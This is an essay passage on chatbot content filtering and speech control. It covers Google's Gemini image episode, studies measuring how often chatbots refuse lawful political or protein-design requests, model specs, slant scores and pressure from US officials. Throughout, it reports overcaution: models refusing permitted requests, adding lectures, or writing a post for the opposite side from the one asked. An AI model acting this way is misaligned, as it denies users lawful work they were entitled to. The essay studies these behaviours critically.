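Disclosure would also help anyone who suspects companies of censorship. Dodge and colleagues could count what the word list removed only because they could rebuild C4 without it. Years before the letter, Gebru had proposed that every dataset come with a standard document called a datasheet. She told The Markup that the idea came from her experience as a circuit designer. Companies have been slow to follow. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the technical reports for GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and several other models, and only vague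 descriptions in many of the rest.

The demand for accountability is harder to separate from control of speech. A company that must answer for everything its chatbot writes has a reason to block lawful text too, because it loses more from a scandal or lawsuit than from disappointing a novelist. The word "outputs" covers both a false criminal accusation and the sheriff's speech. A law could limit liability to wrongful decisions and false statements about real people, and it would still address much of the field's concern with jobs, loans and arrests. Without that limit, a rule aimed at companies could restrict their users, as Stokes would expect.

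### How far his camps are caricatures

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, describe the stereotypes of AI ethics and AI safety to challenge them. In the stereotype, ethics people care about inequality, bias, concentrated power, the mistreatment of workers and the environment. They think these problems have social roots, and they reject the excitement about recent AI. These concerns do not include offensive language, although "bias" can include stereotypes. Stokes's picture of AI ethicists as language police therefore bears little resemblance even to the common stereotype of them.

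Stokes's Intelligence Deniers are much closer to the stereotype of ethics people. But in that stereotype, ethics people also believe that developers have a great deal of control over what their technology does and should take responsibility for it, which is odd for people who supposedly treat every technical fix as a defence of the status quo.

Bristow and colleagues also argue that people combine their views too freely to fit into any small set of camps. Two people can disagree about whether intelligence can be measured but agree that AI companies hold too much power. Stokes, whose own loyalties are mixed, is a good example. His map has more room for such people than the usual two-sided account, but he gives up that advantage when he predicts that everyone will join one of two camps. Bristow and colleagues warn that this kind of sorting can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

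In 2023, Stokes's scorn for Gebru was aimed at a more specific argument. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who discussed their work at Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, argue that the pursuit of general AI grew out of a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, with roots in eugenics. Stokes calls such arguments "elaborate, genealogical conspiracy theories". The argument is genealogical, but it doesn't depend on a secret plot. It is weak because an idea's origin is little evidence of why someone holds it today. Bristow and colleagues also point out that even the critics who make the argument accept that they don't know how far AI developers share these ideologies.

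Stokes's claim that the field holds the technology in contempt is better supported. Bender told a US House committee, much as he reported, that "artificial intelligence" is best understood as a marketing term. Her stated reason was practical, since talking about "automation" makes it easier to ask who benefits, who gets hurt and who is accountable. But others in the field went further and mocked language models as fancy autocomplete, while the models kept improving, as Stokes had predicted. *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, accepts most of the field's arguments as valid and essential, but says that because of this ridicule almost everyone outside the group refuses to listen to the rest.

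Some critics of AI have since adjusted their language. The newsletter Cybernetic Forests has moved away from the parrot comparison when describing agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and instead calls them "stochastic flocks". It also says the parrot was only one part of a longer paper.

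## What filters do and who decides the rules

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google let users of its Gemini chatbot generate images of people. Within three weeks users had posted pictures of racially diverse Nazis, and many complained that they could hardly get a picture of a white person. The New York Times opinion column *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) collected other examples. Gemini would draw Lenin but not Hitler, and people who asked for a Norman Rockwell image got a lecture on "harmful stereotypes". In text, it would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family. The results were not uniform, though. Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* shows that a request for the Founding Fathers on 21 February produced groups of almost entirely white men in white wigs.

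Google switched the feature off for pictures of people. Raghavan, the senior vice president who explained the decision, blamed two faults. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, because someone in any country might ask for football players or a person walking a dog, but the tuning made no exception for requests that should not produce a range, such as a historical scene or "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

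Raghavan did not describe the tuning in detail. One simple method is to add hidden words to the user's request, so that "a doctor" becomes "a doctor, South Asian, female" before it reaches the image model. That helps with doctors, whom image models might otherwise draw mostly as white men, but it gives absurd results for a German soldier in 1943 unless somebody has written an exception.

Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics, and others blamed Google's culture. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, accused the company of timidity. It found varying the people understandable in imaginary scenes, but not in pictures of actual history. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, answered in Time that Gemini showed Google had failed to apply the field's lessons. Her method is to list the foreseeable uses and misuses of a system, and then work out what the system should do in each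 case. A team that did this would have had "historical picture" on its list. Mitchell guessed that the people at Google who were good at such work had too little power. Google had fired her three years earlier, so she was judging from outside.

Her defence also contains a concession. She thought the developers had been largely right to worry about showing too many white people, and suspected they had built a component to produce darker skin tones. She suggested they had foreseen that problem, but not the historical one, partly because public awareness of bias had made it obvious that a pro-white result would be a publicity disaster.

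If she is right, the Gemini case supplies a link missing from Stokes's argument: researchers publicise a bias, a company fears the headlines, and its engineers add a crude correction. On this account, AI ethics had some influence on the goal, but Google chose the method and released it without adequate testing. This is a weaker charge than the claim that ethicists wrote the rules, but Mitchell's article does not refute it.

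Phan's *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* treats the accusations of "anti-white bias" as part of a longer culture war over diversity at technology companies. That culture war may explain why the episode got so much attention, but the pictures were still bad, and Raghavan himself called them "embarrassing and wrong".

Google could also have changed the training data instead of people's requests. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* gives the example of Adobe, which paid photographers to take thousands of pictures for its image generator. Platformer doubts that other companies would pay for this. It also suggests loosening the restrictions, arguing that chatbots are generally "too censorious" for adults. For example, ChatGPT once refused to show the article's author a picture it had made of a teddy bear.

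### How often chatbots refuse lawful requests

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested chatbots on lawful but controversial requests. For *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) gave six chatbots 28 prompts each in January 2024, 168 in all, though Mchangama later gave the total as 268 in a talk for Big Think. Some prompts asked for the main arguments for a view, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments. Others asked for a Facebook post defending the view or its opposite. The researchers discarded one chatbot, Cohere's Coral, because it often argued the wrong side or made no sense.

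The other five chatbots produced what the user asked for 59% of the time on average. They fulfilled 94% of the requests for arguments but only 39% of the requests for posts, and Claude wrote none of the 18 posts. On some topics the chatbots defended one side but not the other. The researchers also counted as an answer a response in which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, gave 55 words to the case against transgender women in women's sport and 92 words to why that case was wrong.

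Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the exercise in August and September 2025 with eight models and 64 prompts each.

| Company | Requests fulfilled, 2024 | Requests fulfilled, 2025 | Facebook posts only, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | not tested | 95% | 93% |
| Mistral AI | not tested | 95% | 93% |
| Google | 46% | 91% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 80% | 68% |
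| DeepSeek | not tested | 80% | 80% |
| Anthropic | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Alibaba | not tested | 53% | 40% |

All three companies tested in both rounds refused less in 2025. The two sets of prompts differed, the researchers chose the topics, and they sent each prompt only once, in English, so small gaps between companies mean little. The drop in refusals at Google and Anthropic is too large to dismiss on those grounds. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports still lower refusal rates for other models on political requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 1%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 8%. Grok 4.3 from xAI had the highest rate, 10%, although xAI's earlier model had refused nothing in the think tank's test.

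Counting refusals misses cases where a chatbot accepts the request and then argues the other side. Greene and Shapiro looked for these cases more systematically in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*. They drew 50 headlines at random from 30 American news sources, had language models turn them into 264 opinion questions, and asked four models to answer each question both directly and as a social media post.

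None of the models refused anything. But when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 wrote one arguing "yes" 22% of the time. The software that classified each post's position was right in only 89% of the cases that people checked, so some of these reversals may be misclassifications. Gemini and Grok, though, had much lower rates with the same software, which suggests that most of the difference is real. The models reversed positions most often on the dismissal of government officials, when asked to play down its effects. When asked for posts against free speech, GPT-4o reversed the position on four questions out of five.

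In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, published results that fit neither side's account. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places where people may freely criticise the authorities, such as Chile and Britain, and 34% of requests about places that punish such criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% and 59% respectively, GPT-5.2 showed almost no difference between the two groups, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests.

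The researchers had switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters, so the refusals probably came from the models. They could not tell whether training data, fine-tuning or deliberate restrictions had caused them. But a campaign against offensive words probably doesn't explain why a chatbot would protect the Saudi crown prince. If speech control matters because it shields the powerful, this result is more serious than a lecture about Norman Rockwell, and neither of Stokes's essays discusses a similar case.

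Over-refusal is also common outside politics. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that posed the same task for increasingly dangerous targets. In one set, the targets were a human protein, a protein from tuberculosis bacteria, and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. All the models received the same requests, but their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The company that supplied a model strongly predicted its refusal rate, and Anthropic's models were far more likely to refuse.

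Almost all of Anthropic's refusals fell under one safety category, and the researchers attribute them to the system around the models rather than to the models. They also scored how well each model separated dangerous requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 did best, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than its predecessors but was no better at spotting dangerous requests, and it scored 65% lower.

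Some refusals are still worth having. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A test that counts every refusal as censorship would rank Gemini highest. The free-speech researchers avoid this mistake by excluding illegal content from their prompts, and they accept that companies need safeguards. Cases in between, such as the novelist's speech for a segregationist sheriff, are harder to judge.

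### Whose values a chatbot expresses

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026. The two companies ask for much the same behaviour on contested political questions. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default, pursue no agenda and describe the significant positions fairly. Anthropic compares Claude to a judge or civil servant, who serves people of every party and keeps quiet about their own politics. It wants Claude to make the best case for a view when asked, but not normally to volunteer an opinion on a divisive issue.

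Both companies limit this balance. Anthropic wants Claude to state well-established facts plainly even when they are unwelcome, and OpenAI does not want its models to treat grave human rights violations as open questions.

These documents let outsiders compare a chatbot's behaviour with its maker's intentions, but the companies' usage policies, which tell customers what they may ask for, are vaguer. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight companies, all but xAI, had rules on hate speech, and only Mistral AI listed precisely which groups its rules protected. None of the eight disclosed its training data, and all of them disclosed little about the reinforcement-learning stage.

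Users can't find out the rules by asking the chatbot either. The Oversight Board saw models refuse to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping on the grounds that they never criticised named leaders, then write the same flyer about Donald Trump.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also measures political slant, using an even-handedness score meant to capture whether a model treats requests from opposing political sides alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Extra training for consistency raised another model's score from 82% to 98%, so developers can reduce this kind of slant if they want to.

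The scores do not show which side a model favours. They depend on another language model's judgement of whether two answers are equally good, and that model may have its own slant. The scores also do not measure accuracy, since a model could get full marks for writing equally persuasive essays for a true claim and a false one.

Owners do not always get the politics they intend. xAI presented Grok as "anti-woke", but Greene and Shapiro cite an earlier study by other researchers that found Grok 3's answers leaned heavily to the left. This makes it harder to attribute every left-leaning answer to a trust-and-safety team, since the text a model learns from may also lean left. Owners can also intervene abruptly. In May 2025, after somebody changed its hidden instructions, Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa with users who had not asked about it.

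A company that tries to build a chatbot with no values in it still has to make value judgments. Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot can answer yes or no, set out both sides, or decline. Even if it sets out both sides, the developer has to decide how many sides there are, how much space each gets, and whether "fetus" or "unborn child" is the ordinary term. The developer must also decide which questions get this treatment. Few people want a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, but many want one on whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

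When a model isn't fine-tuned, the people who wrote and selected its training text set the rules instead. Even adding counterarguments is a decision. When asked for one side of an issue, the five companies' models in the consistency study also gave the other side between 27% and 42% of the time, which the researchers attributed to the trainers' preferences about style.

None of this makes all choices equally good. A company can still publish its defaults, let users change them, and treat opposing requests alike.

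Downloadable models let more people choose the rules. Anyone with the skill and a suitable computer can run one without the company's content filter, write their own instructions, or fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The novelist could get the sheriff's speech that way. Reason, a libertarian magazine, welcomed this after the Gemini episode and quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared the value of diverse AI assistants to that of "a free and diverse press".

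Open models can still be restrictive, though. Alibaba's Qwen, the most restrictive model in the 2025 test, was downloadable, and both it and DeepSeek's model refused requests about the Tiananmen massacre and the treatment of Uyghurs. Most people will use their app's default settings. Anyone who can retrain a model that refuses to write the sheriff's speech can also retrain one that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group.

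### Pressure from officials

In December 2024, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published a staff report alleging that the Biden administration had tried to control AI to suppress speech. In March 2025, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out whether the administration had pressed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products, as Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* recounts.

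In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, also a Republican, threatened Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might deceive consumers. Platformer pointed out that this was the opposite of Jordan's complaint, since Bailey was objecting that companies had not censored their models enough. A ranking of presidents is a political opinion, which American law strongly protects when a person expresses it.

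Later in July 2025, Trump used the government's power as a customer by signing an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, and cited an AI model's altered pictures of the Founding Fathers and Vikings, an evident reference to Gemini. In December, the White House budget office issued instructions for putting these principles into contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

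This order went furthest of the three efforts towards a lasting rule. It covers only what the government buys, but it could affect other customers too, because a company may prefer to keep one set of defaults for everyone. It is also an odd standard of neutrality, since it opposes ideology but singles out only one.

Yet the order lets a supplier show compliance partly by disclosing its hidden instructions, specifications and test results. Bender, Gebru and Mitchell had asked for similar disclosure in 2023, though for different reasons and with the public in mind.

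The professors and journalists whom Stokes calls language police can embarrass a company, and the Gemini case suggests that fear of embarrassment can change a product. Officials can demand a company's records, threaten to sue it or take away its contracts. A critic concerned with control over what machines write would have to rank those powers well above a professor's article, whichever party holds them. Stokes's unease about technocrats controlling AI is consistent with that ranking, but he wrote his two main essays before these three efforts.

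Vague company rules make it easier for officials to pressure a company. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama warned in 2024 that a company without a clear written standard has no rule to cite when an official privately pressures it to change its chatbot's answers.
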